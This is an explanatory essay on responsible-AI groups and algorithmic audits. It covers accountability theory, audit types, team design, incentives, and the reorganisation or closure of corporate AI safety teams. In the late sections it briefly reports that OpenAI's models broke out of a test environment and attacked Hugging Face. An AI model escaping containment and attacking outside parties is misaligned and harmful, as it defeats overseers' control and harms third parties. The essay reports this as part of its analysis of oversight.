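# Responsible-AI Groups and Algorithmic Audits as Means of Holding AI Developers and Users to Account

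## What responsible-AI groups and algorithmic audits are

A responsible-AI group is a team, office or committee inside an organisation that works to find and reduce the harms of the organisation's AI systems. An algorithmic audit assesses a particular system or organisation against stated expectations so that someone can hold the organisation to account. The two overlap because a group may audit systems itself, hire an auditor, or have to respond to an auditor it did not invite.

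In an invented example, a haulage company gets several thousand applications a year for warehouse jobs. It buys a tool that scores and ranks the applicants, so that recruiters read only the top of the list. The vendor built the tool and trained it on records of past hires. The haulage company sets the cut-off score, and its recruiters decide whom to interview. Its responsible-AI group, made up of a lawyer, a data analyst and a personnel manager, asks the vendor for test results, records whom the tool might harm, and tells the head of personnel whether the company can start using it. Six months later, an auditor compares the shares of women and men who get past the cut-off, checks how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and reports to the board.

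In this case, the vendor is accountable for the tool and the haulage company for how it uses the tool. An audit of the software alone would miss a badly chosen cut-off. The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) took a similar view in *Auditing algorithms* (2022), writing that they were concerned with the whole process behind a decision, including any human review.

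### What accountability requires

In everyday use, "accountability" means something close to good behaviour, which is too vague to check. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also applies well to AI developers and users.

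Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens sides with those who include possible sanctions in the definition, because without them the actor is only handing over information. Only the possibility is required, so a forum that examines an actor closely, finds nothing wrong and punishes nobody has still held it to account. The forum also doesn't need to impose sanctions itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament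 to put pressure on the minister. This matters for AI because few auditors have any power over the companies they examine.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and puts it more bluntly: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun also adds a final step, changing the system, on the grounds that the purpose of looking back is to guide what happens next.

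Now suppose the haulage company's analyst finds that the tool ranks women well below men with the same experience, and puts the finding in a slide deck. Even if the measurement is excellent, nobody has to respond to it, and the company can keep running the tool without risking anything. Posting the slides online would not be enough either, because published information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. For this reason, Bovens treats openness as only a precondition of accountability. The finding could help hold the company to account if company rules required the head of personnel to answer it within thirty days and let the board switch the tool off.

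Audit findings often lead to no action. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits achieve what the auditors want. Participants in the DRCF's consultations said that too little is sometimes done after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no way to seek redress.

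An audit can also meet its formal requirements without constraining anyone. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five reports in which forensic laboratories had audited software that they use to analyse DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the published standard for such audits. Under that standard, an audit is expected to restrict the software's use wherever testing shows that it fails, but none of the five reports set such limits. Laboratories cite compliance with the standard to persuade judges that the software's output is fit for a criminal trial. When a weak or narrow audit makes a system look sounder than anyone has shown it to be, this is usually called audit-washing.

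### What counts as an audit

Under the definition that Birhane and colleagues use, an audit is an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. A check by the engineers who built the system is not independent, though one by colleagues from a separate team can be. The target must be specific, such as a product, a model or a dataset, so a paper about fairness in the abstract is not an audit. The expectations, or audit criteria, can be as loose as a list of AI principles or as exact as a numerical threshold.

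Several other activities resemble an audit and often supply material for one, and the closest is model evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit may involve both, but it has to be systematic and based on evidence, and a qualified party has to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The vendor is doing an evaluation when it measures how well its ranking predicts job performance, while an outsider who checks the vendor's claim that the tool ignores age is doing verification. Either becomes part of an audit once someone compares the result with a criterion and reports a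 conclusion that others can rely on.

An impact assessment is an earlier step, a written forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may affect and how. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe such assessments as more open-ended than audits, with room for the trade-offs behind a decision to release, and note that much the same staff tend to carry out both. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether they must reach a verdict. An effective outside audit has to produce an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. The haulage company's group can end a thoughtful impact assessment with six open questions, but an audit that ended that way would be unfinished.

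Certification is a formal declaration that a system meets a standard. The EU's AI Act sets out a certification scheme for high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that these systems need a conformity assessment and a CE mark before they go on the market. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, makes the assessment. An audit produces findings, while a certificate is a decision that may be based on them. It is therefore clearer to keep the two apart, although *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists both conformity assessment and certification as types of audit. Certification also depends on an agreed standard, which much of the field lacks. In the DRCF's view, an audit without such a standard can offer advice but not assurance.

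### Who performs the audit

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, while outsiders carry out external audits, either under contract with the organisation or without its invitation. The difference affects what the auditors can see and what they can say in public.

Internal auditors usually see the most and are well placed to get a problem fixed, but outsiders seldom learn what they found or whether anyone acted on it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, cites a rare exception that became news in 2018, in which Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm it was considering after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Raji and colleagues write that internal auditors have a conflict of interest and tend to concentrate on whatever is easiest for the company to measure.

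Contracted auditors come from outside the company, but the client often controls what becomes public. The researchers Wilson and Mislove audited pymetrics, a vendor of candidate-screening software, under contract, examining its code and testing its software with deliberately biased data. pymetrics paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company advertised a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter. HireVue, another vendor of candidate-screening software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

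Uninvited auditors can publish without anyone's permission. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica examined a score used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. But this independence leaves auditors with poor access to the systems they examine. Birhane and colleagues add that such auditors risk retaliation by the company and attacks on their methods.

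The vocabulary for these arrangements is a mess, and a reader who moves between sources will find the same auditor under different names.

| Arrangement | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | First-party | First party | Internal |
| Outsider under contract | Second-party | Second or third party, depending on the engagement | Internal |
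| Uninvited outsider | Third-party | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | External |

Researchers disagree about whether the uninvited work in the bottom row counts as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also excludes it, because it calls for auditors to have formal access to the system. The case for including it is how much it has achieved. Raji and colleagues credit outside watchdogs with prompting lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the redesign of deployed systems. ProPublica had a named target and a clear expectation, and its findings reached people who could demand answers, so the wider usage seems better.

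The middle row matters for the law because the EU's Digital Services Act calls the auditors of large platforms "independent", while Birhane and colleagues class them as internal, since they work under contract to the platform. One can therefore learn little from an audit's label without knowing who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor could see and who decided on publication.

### A short history

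Algorithmic audits derive at least as much from field experiments as from accountancy. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. Real people went through the process of looking for a home, and researchers measured whether race changed how they were treated. To detect discrimination in hiring, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the responses. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) gives advocates and community organisers part of the credit for the audit study, and warns that later experiments lost touch with the communities that face the discrimination.

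*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines owned and travel agents across the country used. SABRE often listed an American flight first even when other flights were much shorter and cheaper, and the airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

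Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would do for modern platforms. The code is too complicated to interpret by reading it, its behaviour depends on the data that goes in, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading the code was one of five designs that they compared:

- Researchers obtain the code and inspect it.
- They ask users what the platform showed them, or collect records of it.
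- They send the platform repeated automated queries and save the answers, which is known as scraping.
- They write programs that pose as users, known as sock puppets.
- They recruit a large number of real people as testers.

Surveys and scraping reveal differences in treatment but leave the cause uncertain, because the researcher does not assign traits at random. Sock puppets let the researcher do so. In 2014, however, both scraping and sock puppets risked breaching the platforms' terms of service and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so Sandvig and colleagues thought recruited testers the most promising. They also expected algorithm audits to be more combative than housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords without focusing on any one of them, because an algorithm audit would name a single company and that company would fight back.

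Within a few years, uninvited audits such as ProPublica's and Gender Shades, a study of facial recognition products, had made algorithmic bias a public issue. Companies and public bodies responded in the late 2010s with lists of AI principles. The European Commission's expert group issued guidelines in 2019 that included accountability among seven requirements and, as quoted by Verma and colleagues, gave auditability a "key role". Such principles were harder to apply than to write, and large technology firms created teams to work on the problem, including Microsoft's Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics group, Google's Ethical AI group, Facebook's Responsible AI team and a Twitter team for machine-learning ethics.

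Legal duties followed in 2021, when New York City passed Local Law 144, the first US law to require audits of hiring software. The EU's Digital Services Act then required very large platforms to undergo a yearly audit, in which an independent organisation assesses compliance with all the Act's obligations (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

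California later regulated AI auditors through two bills, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from performing a "covered AI audit" after that date. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of the haulage company against its own principles would probably not count.

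### From principle to consequence

Holding an organisation to account involves a chain of principle, group, review, audit, publication and consequence. At the haulage company, the principle is a public promise to treat applicants fairly. The group turns that promise into rules that a recruiter or vendor can follow. The review approves, changes, delays or refuses the ranking tool before launch. The audit checks what the tool and the recruiters have done to applicants, and publication takes the findings beyond the personnel department to the board, the regulator and the applicants. The consequence may be a new cut-off score, a cancelled contract, a fine or compensation for applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

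## Setting up a responsible-AI group

How an organisation sets up its responsible-AI group heavily affects whether its AI principles become rules that recruiters and engineers follow. It has to choose the group's mandate, place in the hierarchy, staff, powers, budget and measures of success. Many organisations have yet to make these choices. According to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, only 24% of the business leaders it surveyed in 2025 had an AI governance programme. BSI sells training and other services in AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap.

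### Mandate

The group's mandate defines which systems and harms it is responsible for. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, which reports the views of twelve experts, warns that a group responsible for every use of AI soon has more work than it can handle and delays other people's work, while one responsible only for recognised AI projects misses the risks of other uses. If the haulage company's mandate covered only the projects that its IT department runs, the ranking tool would not be reviewed, because the personnel department bought it as recruitment software.

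One compromise is to have the group list every use of AI but look closely only at those that a short checklist marks as high-risk. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) includes such a checklist in its proposed scheme for companies with many independent units.

The mandate also has to be specific enough for different departments to interpret it the same way. In the case study *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), the organisation had general guidelines on AI, but its units disagreed about what was acceptable. A head of content development recalled that a pitch for a popular television show included a picture of a house on the edge of a forest. Colleagues tried to find the location but couldn't, because AI had generated the image.

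### Central teams, committees and outside boards

A central team gives the organisation one set of rules and one place to take a problem, but a few specialists cannot know every product, and product teams may not consult them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

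The usual remedy is to keep the central team and place members in each product unit. Eleven of MIT Sloan Management Review's twelve experts described some mixture of central and local management, although only half agreed outright that the work should be centralised. At the telecoms company Telefónica, for example, the central function helps business units appoint "champions" and makes sure they are trained. A champion can hear about a project while it is still easy to change. But the head of the unit usually decides the champion's pay and priorities, and a champion with no time set aside for the work will drop it when a deadline approaches. Members are in a stronger position if the central team employs and appraises them.

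A cross-department committee suits decisions that need several kinds of knowledge. The chip maker Intel has a council of this kind, which reviews AI projects throughout their life cycle and trains the development teams. But members often have other jobs, and they can approve a project together without any one of them having to answer for it, which is known as the problem of many hands. A committee can reduce this problem by having a named chair sign each decision.

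An outside advisory board brings in people whose careers do not depend on the company. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) report that participants in their responsible-AI workshop thought outsiders could press a company more freely than employees who fear repercussions. But an advisory board sees only what management shows it, and management can usually choose its members and ignore its advice. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum only if executives have to answer its questions.

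The "three lines" model, which comes from corporate risk management, is attractive because nobody makes the final judgment on their own work. The builders are the first line and are responsible for the risks of what they make. Reviewers, the second line, set the rules and check the builders' work. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the builders and reviewers are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

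In practice, it is hard to keep reviewers separate from builders. A reviewer who helps redesign a tool may later have to judge her own advice, and builders may get careless if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. The lack of agreed standards also hampers auditors. One executive complained in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* that fairness has no equivalent of accounting principles.

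BSI found little evidence that any one design for a responsible-AI group consistently outperforms the others, and most of the research could not show which works best. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. For a large company, a central team with its own paid members in the product units seems the best choice, because those members know the products but don't depend on the unit's head for promotion. Internal auditors can then check the team's work. This arrangement is expensive, and a small company will need something simpler.

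### A charter without enforcement: the Stanford and LVMH study

From June 2024 to May 2025, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH assessed a multinational whose business units held most of the power. The company had more than 50 units in sectors such as retail and hospitality, and each had its own data infrastructure and made its own decisions about AI. Headquarters had issued a charter of principles, including fairness, privacy and explainability. The charter formally applied to every unit, but headquarters was still developing a way to check compliance.

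The researchers reviewed selected systems in batches, prioritizing those that were high-risk or frequently used, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. They collected written answers, interviewed staff at headquarters and in the units, and read internal documents.

They found that units interpreted the charter according to their own priorities, and that its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. Technical teams had tools for testing fairness but were often unsure which measures suited their case. The company often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit could deal with an incident without the rest of the company learning from it.

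These findings are based on what people said about their work and what the documents recorded. The researchers did not inspect code or data or test any model, so they could not tell whether the better-organised units had fairer systems. Five of the nine authors worked for LVMH. The team presented the exercise to staff as a chance to learn because it believed people get defensive when they feel evaluated. That probably made the answers more candid, but it also meant that no unit passed or failed.

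The study ends by proposing three layers. Headquarters sets minimum standards, including document templates and defined roles. A central team provides tools and training, and collects feedback. The units apply the standards, monitor their own systems and report incidents. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advise companies to put visibility ahead of control, so that headquarters knows where units use AI and how they evaluate it, but does not dictate every step. This would deal with much of the ignorance they found. Visibility would not help if a unit reported a serious problem and carried on regardless. Headquarters would then need the power to intervene.

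### Reporting lines

The group also needs a boss, whose own targets will affect what the group can do. There is little direct evidence on this, so the comparison below is based mostly on each department's purpose.

| The group reports to | What it gains | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Time and freedom to investigate | Its work stays far from release decisions |
| Product | Early sight of plans and access to engineers | Its boss wants the launch to go ahead |
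| Legal | Authority wherever the law is clear | It neglects harms that are lawful, and keeps findings confidential |
| Policy | Knowledge of regulators and critics | It drifts into public relations |
| The board | A way round executives who block it | Directors meet seldom and rely on summaries |

Some research supports the first and last rows. Interviewees told Rakova and colleagues that academic measures differ greatly from the click rates, customer retention and other measures that product teams track, so a product team can find a research group's results hard to use. The same paper discusses earlier work on corporate privacy that recommended getting onto the board's agenda to secure attention and money.

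According to BSI, companies typically create the post of chief AI officer to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption, which gives the officer much the same conflict of interest as a head of product. At the haulage company, the head of personnel is a poor choice of boss for the group because that person wants to fill vacancies quickly. The group would do better to report day to day to the company's chief lawyer, with a right to go to the board without anyone's permission.

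### Staff

Many early groups began with a few employees working in their spare time. In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. The practitioners worked in eight functions, from engineering and law to marketing and human resources, and had more often studied social science than computer science. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone, and eleven volunteered on top of their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for deployment. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

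The researchers found their interviewees through personal referrals, so these figures record how the work began and are not an estimate for the industry. Deng and colleagues later found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, although training and organisational support remained uneven.

Even at some rich companies, volunteers still do responsible-AI work that their employers have not assigned to anyone. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promoted responsible AI at work, nearly all of them at large multinational technology companies. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six volunteered for formal tasks such as training and advising product teams, and the other eight raised concerns as they came up. The researchers deliberately included people without official roles, so these numbers do not measure how common volunteering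 is.

In a small company, the whole group may be one person. Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. He and an academic colleague studied the company in *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026). The start-up was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers an organisation's processes, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements for each system, so developers could work at a certified company without knowing what the law might require of their product.

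The two researchers drew 14 requirements from the Act and presented them to the developers in a workshop. The developers compared each requirement with what they already did, suggested ways to meet it and ranked the suggestions. They favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking. This is awkward for auditors, who depend on the records such requirements produce. The study covers a single company, and Jarvers was evaluating his own programme, though an outside researcher helped run the workshop.

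### Powers and budget

A group can have the power to advise, to demand changes or to stop a release. Advice is the easiest to give because product teams have little to fear from asking for it, but they can also ignore it. Most of the product teams that Ali and colleagues heard about were friendly, yet many still set recommendations aside when a launch was close. One former ethics worker said no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Ethics staff got results by working out who had influence in a product team, winning allies and being careful not to ask engineers for too much. One team might fix a problem that another left alone, depending on who happened to care.

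A group that can demand changes doesn't have to persuade the product team every time, but someone must still check that the team has made the changes. The strongest power is to stop a release. Several groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted veto powers at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They also wanted any decision to stop to be final. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising.

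Teams that fear an absolute veto may bring projects to the group late or avoid describing them as AI, and a mistaken refusal can keep a useful product from people who need it. A reasonable compromise is to let one named executive overrule a refusal in writing, with a copy to the board. The company can then still release the product, but that executive is responsible for the decision.

Formal powers also protect the people who use them. One interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He expected to be the one to find a problem just before or after a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. He added that the people who had to report such problems were often too junior for the decision.

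A responsible-AI group without its own budget has to ask product teams to pay for checks on their own products. Ethics staff sometimes had to persuade these teams to use project funds to collect a better dataset, relabel an old one or pay staff to run a fairness evaluation. The haulage company should set aside money for testing the ranking tool before the vendor or the personnel department has any reason to object to the result.

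### Measures of success and maturity models

A maturity model describes stages of development so that an organisation can see where it stands. It is meant to be more informative than a count of training sessions or published policies, which is easy to produce but reveals little about whether a company's products are safer. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) presents a model built at Microsoft from interviews and focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners. A research paper on the same work, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), appeared at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on Computer Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW). The framework has 24 dimensions in three categories: the organisation's foundations, its teams' approach and their practice.

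In the 2023 model, each dimension has five levels. For leadership and culture they run roughly as follows:

1. Leaders set aside no money for responsible AI and do not reward it.
2. The organisation publishes principles, but any work depends on a few passionate individuals.
3. Leaders provide some resources, while managers cite shipping pressure as a reason to put the work off.
4. Leaders plan for staff and money over the long term, and some teams have incentives to do the work.
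5. All AI teams have such incentives, and the company does not release a product until it has addressed at least the major known risks.

Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn against averaging scores across dimensions, because some matter more than others. Suppose the haulage company scores 5 for its testing tools and 1 for leadership. Its average is 3, the same as a company that scores 3 for both, but its tools may go unused because no manager allows time for them. The researchers suggest having leaders and teams score the organisation separately and treating any disagreement as a sign of where to improve.

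The levels reflect what specialists, many of them at Microsoft, regard as mature. The 2023 document describes itself as a map, not a tool for punishment, and does not test whether organisations at higher levels cause less harm. A high score is therefore at most evidence of a good set-up. To judge the group's results, the haulage company could record how many high-risk tools the group examined before use, how many of its demands led to changes, and how many problems were discovered only later.

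### Incentives

Even a well-designed group has to work with colleagues who are rewarded for other things. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and promotions depended on "North Star" metrics, the headline figures that a company wants to raise, such as revenue or monthly users. Launching on time counts towards these figures, but preventing harm does not, and prevented harms are hard to count.

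A responsible-AI group that does its job well has little to show for it, because the harms it prevents never occur. If the haulage company's group delays the ranking tool by two months to correct how it scores women, the company can add up the extra hours that recruiters spent reading applications, but it cannot point to any women whom the tool wrongly rejected.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to find evidence that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he saw no evidence that strong during his time there. Reorganisations made the work harder. They gave him three bosses in three months and broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

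The most direct response is to give the product team and the responsible-AI group shared targets. Practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study wanted product teams' performance indicators to include responsible AI, so that the engineers who build a tool would also gain from making it safe. The risk is that people will try to meet the number rather than make the tool safe. When one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, a question that often had no clear answer. Some practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than missing ones. Targets that the team controls, such as finishing the tests before launch and correcting faults by a set date, are harder to misuse, although they are a weaker measure of the effect on applicants.

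Companies can also make a senior executive personally responsible for harms as well as launches. BSI argues that putting a named person in control brings clarity and direction. It also makes it harder for departments to pass a problem around. But an executive whose bonus depends only on the launch has the same conflict of interest as the staff below. The executive therefore needs a personal stake in preventing harm, such as a bonus that falls when the company ignores a serious finding.

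Some ethics staff avoid the conflict by presenting their work as a way to improve the product. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another said the changes he proposed did not make models less accurate in practice, although engineers feared they would. This approach works when making a product safer also makes it better. It is much less useful when the right decision is not to use AI for a feature at all, a situation several interviewees had faced.

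Others appeal to money. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they argued for fixing problems before launch because it was much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards, and some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), another interview study, found that no approach, including regulation, was guaranteed to work. The appeal to money persuades executives only if they think a journalist, regulator or outside auditor might discover the problem.

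## Judging whether a responsible-AI group has real authority

A responsible-AI group can keep its name, staff and published principles long after product teams have stopped listening to it. A board member or an outsider can check six things to find out whether the group has any authority. The board member can demand records, while the outsider usually has to rely on leaks or what the company publishes.

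| What to check | What a board member can ask for | What an outsider may be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Releases changed or stopped | A log of what the group asked for and what the product team did | Delayed launches and withdrawn features |
| Access before release | The date the group got each system, and what it could test | Test dates in published safety reports |
| Filled posts | Authorised and filled posts, month by month | Departures, job adverts, public budgets |
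| A written charter | The charter, and the name of anyone who can overrule the group | A published charter |
| Regular meetings | Minutes and attendance lists | Very little, unless a government auditor looks |
| Protection for staff who object | What later happened to the jobs and pay of people who objected | Exit agreements, lawsuits, open letters |

The releases a group has changed are the most important evidence of its authority, because everything else in the table is a means to that end. A director should count changes as well as refusals, since a group that has stopped nothing in three years may just have careful colleagues. It also helps to ask when the group last opposed a launch that a senior executive wanted. If nobody can remember a case, either the group had no reason to object or it kept its objections to itself.

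Staff positions, charters and meetings are easy to provide, so they prove little about whether a group has real authority. Their absence is much stronger evidence that it doesn't, because a handful of people cannot review hundreds of systems and nobody can appeal to an unwritten rule. Protection for objectors is the hardest to judge in advance, because it only becomes visible after someone has objected, and that person may have lost their job by then.

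At the haulage company, a director could ask for the group's file on the ranking tool. If it shows that the group asked for a lower cut-off in March and the personnel department made the change in April, the group has some authority. Minutes recording only that the group "noted" the tool would be very weak evidence of authority.

### Closures from 2020 to 2024

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 the company fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The team survived, so a count of responsible-AI teams would not have reflected these events.

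Twitter's machine-learning ethics team did well on the most important check, whether a group's work changes products. In 2021 it published its finding that the site's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people and women, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos that way. But such a record does not protect a team from a new owner. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off nearly the whole team within weeks.

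Microsoft shrank its Ethics and Society team in 2022 and abolished it in March 2023. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI to write its rules, but lost people who had helped designers apply them. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group that builds its generative AI products.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Not receiving promised computing power hinders this kind of research much as an unfilled post would.

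The same month, journalists revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized", but said he could not see what was going on behind the scenes.

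### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design safeguards. By 2026 the company was reorganising much of its safety work. In February it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Members moved to other roles, and the team's leader became "chief futurist". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, and that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

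In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic model risks, at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Recounting the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

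OpenAI denied the story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added this statement to the article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

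The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe senior people who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. According to OpenAI, Jain is now responsible for considering all the risks together. The important question is whether she can hold back a release and has staff who look for dangers that span several subjects. The Hugging Face attack was such a case, since it involved both hacking skill and a failure to contain the models.

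Headcount doesn't show whether a group has real authority either. During the court battle between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Zico Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He listed Preparedness among several groups, and said that other teams had taken on some of the dissolved teams' research. Kolter chairs a board committee with the formal power to delay a release. An example of a release the committee had delayed, with its reasons, would be better evidence of authority than the 200 staff.

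### Google's move of its responsibility team

Google's reorganisation in September 2026 changed who one of its responsibility teams reported to. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that the company was moving the team of about 90 people from DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, closer to its lobbying and public-policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports concerns about access.

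The move could help, because a team outside DeepMind does not depend on DeepMind's managers for pay and promotion and so may find it easier to criticise their models. But the team could also lose the everyday contact that lets it hear about models months before launch, and its new bosses have their own reasons to want good news. The fears would be largely unfounded if the team still got every major model early enough to change it and could send its findings to the board without global affairs editing them. Even a team of 90 would make little difference if it first saw a model when the press release was being drafted.

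### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier its president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes the dispute. Koch wrote it with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and all three support whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI.

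OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later repeated the accusation but, according to Koch and his co-authors, gave no further evidence. The researchers deny it and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an OpenAI computing error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had worked with executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

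The public evidence does not show who is right. A company needs confidentiality rules, and safety staff may know exactly how to misuse a model. But these researchers' work included talking to outsiders, so much depends on what OpenAI had authorised them to share. The written procedure, the messages in question and a record of how the company treated similar lapses by other staff would do much to settle the dispute, as would a review by someone who does not report to the executives involved.

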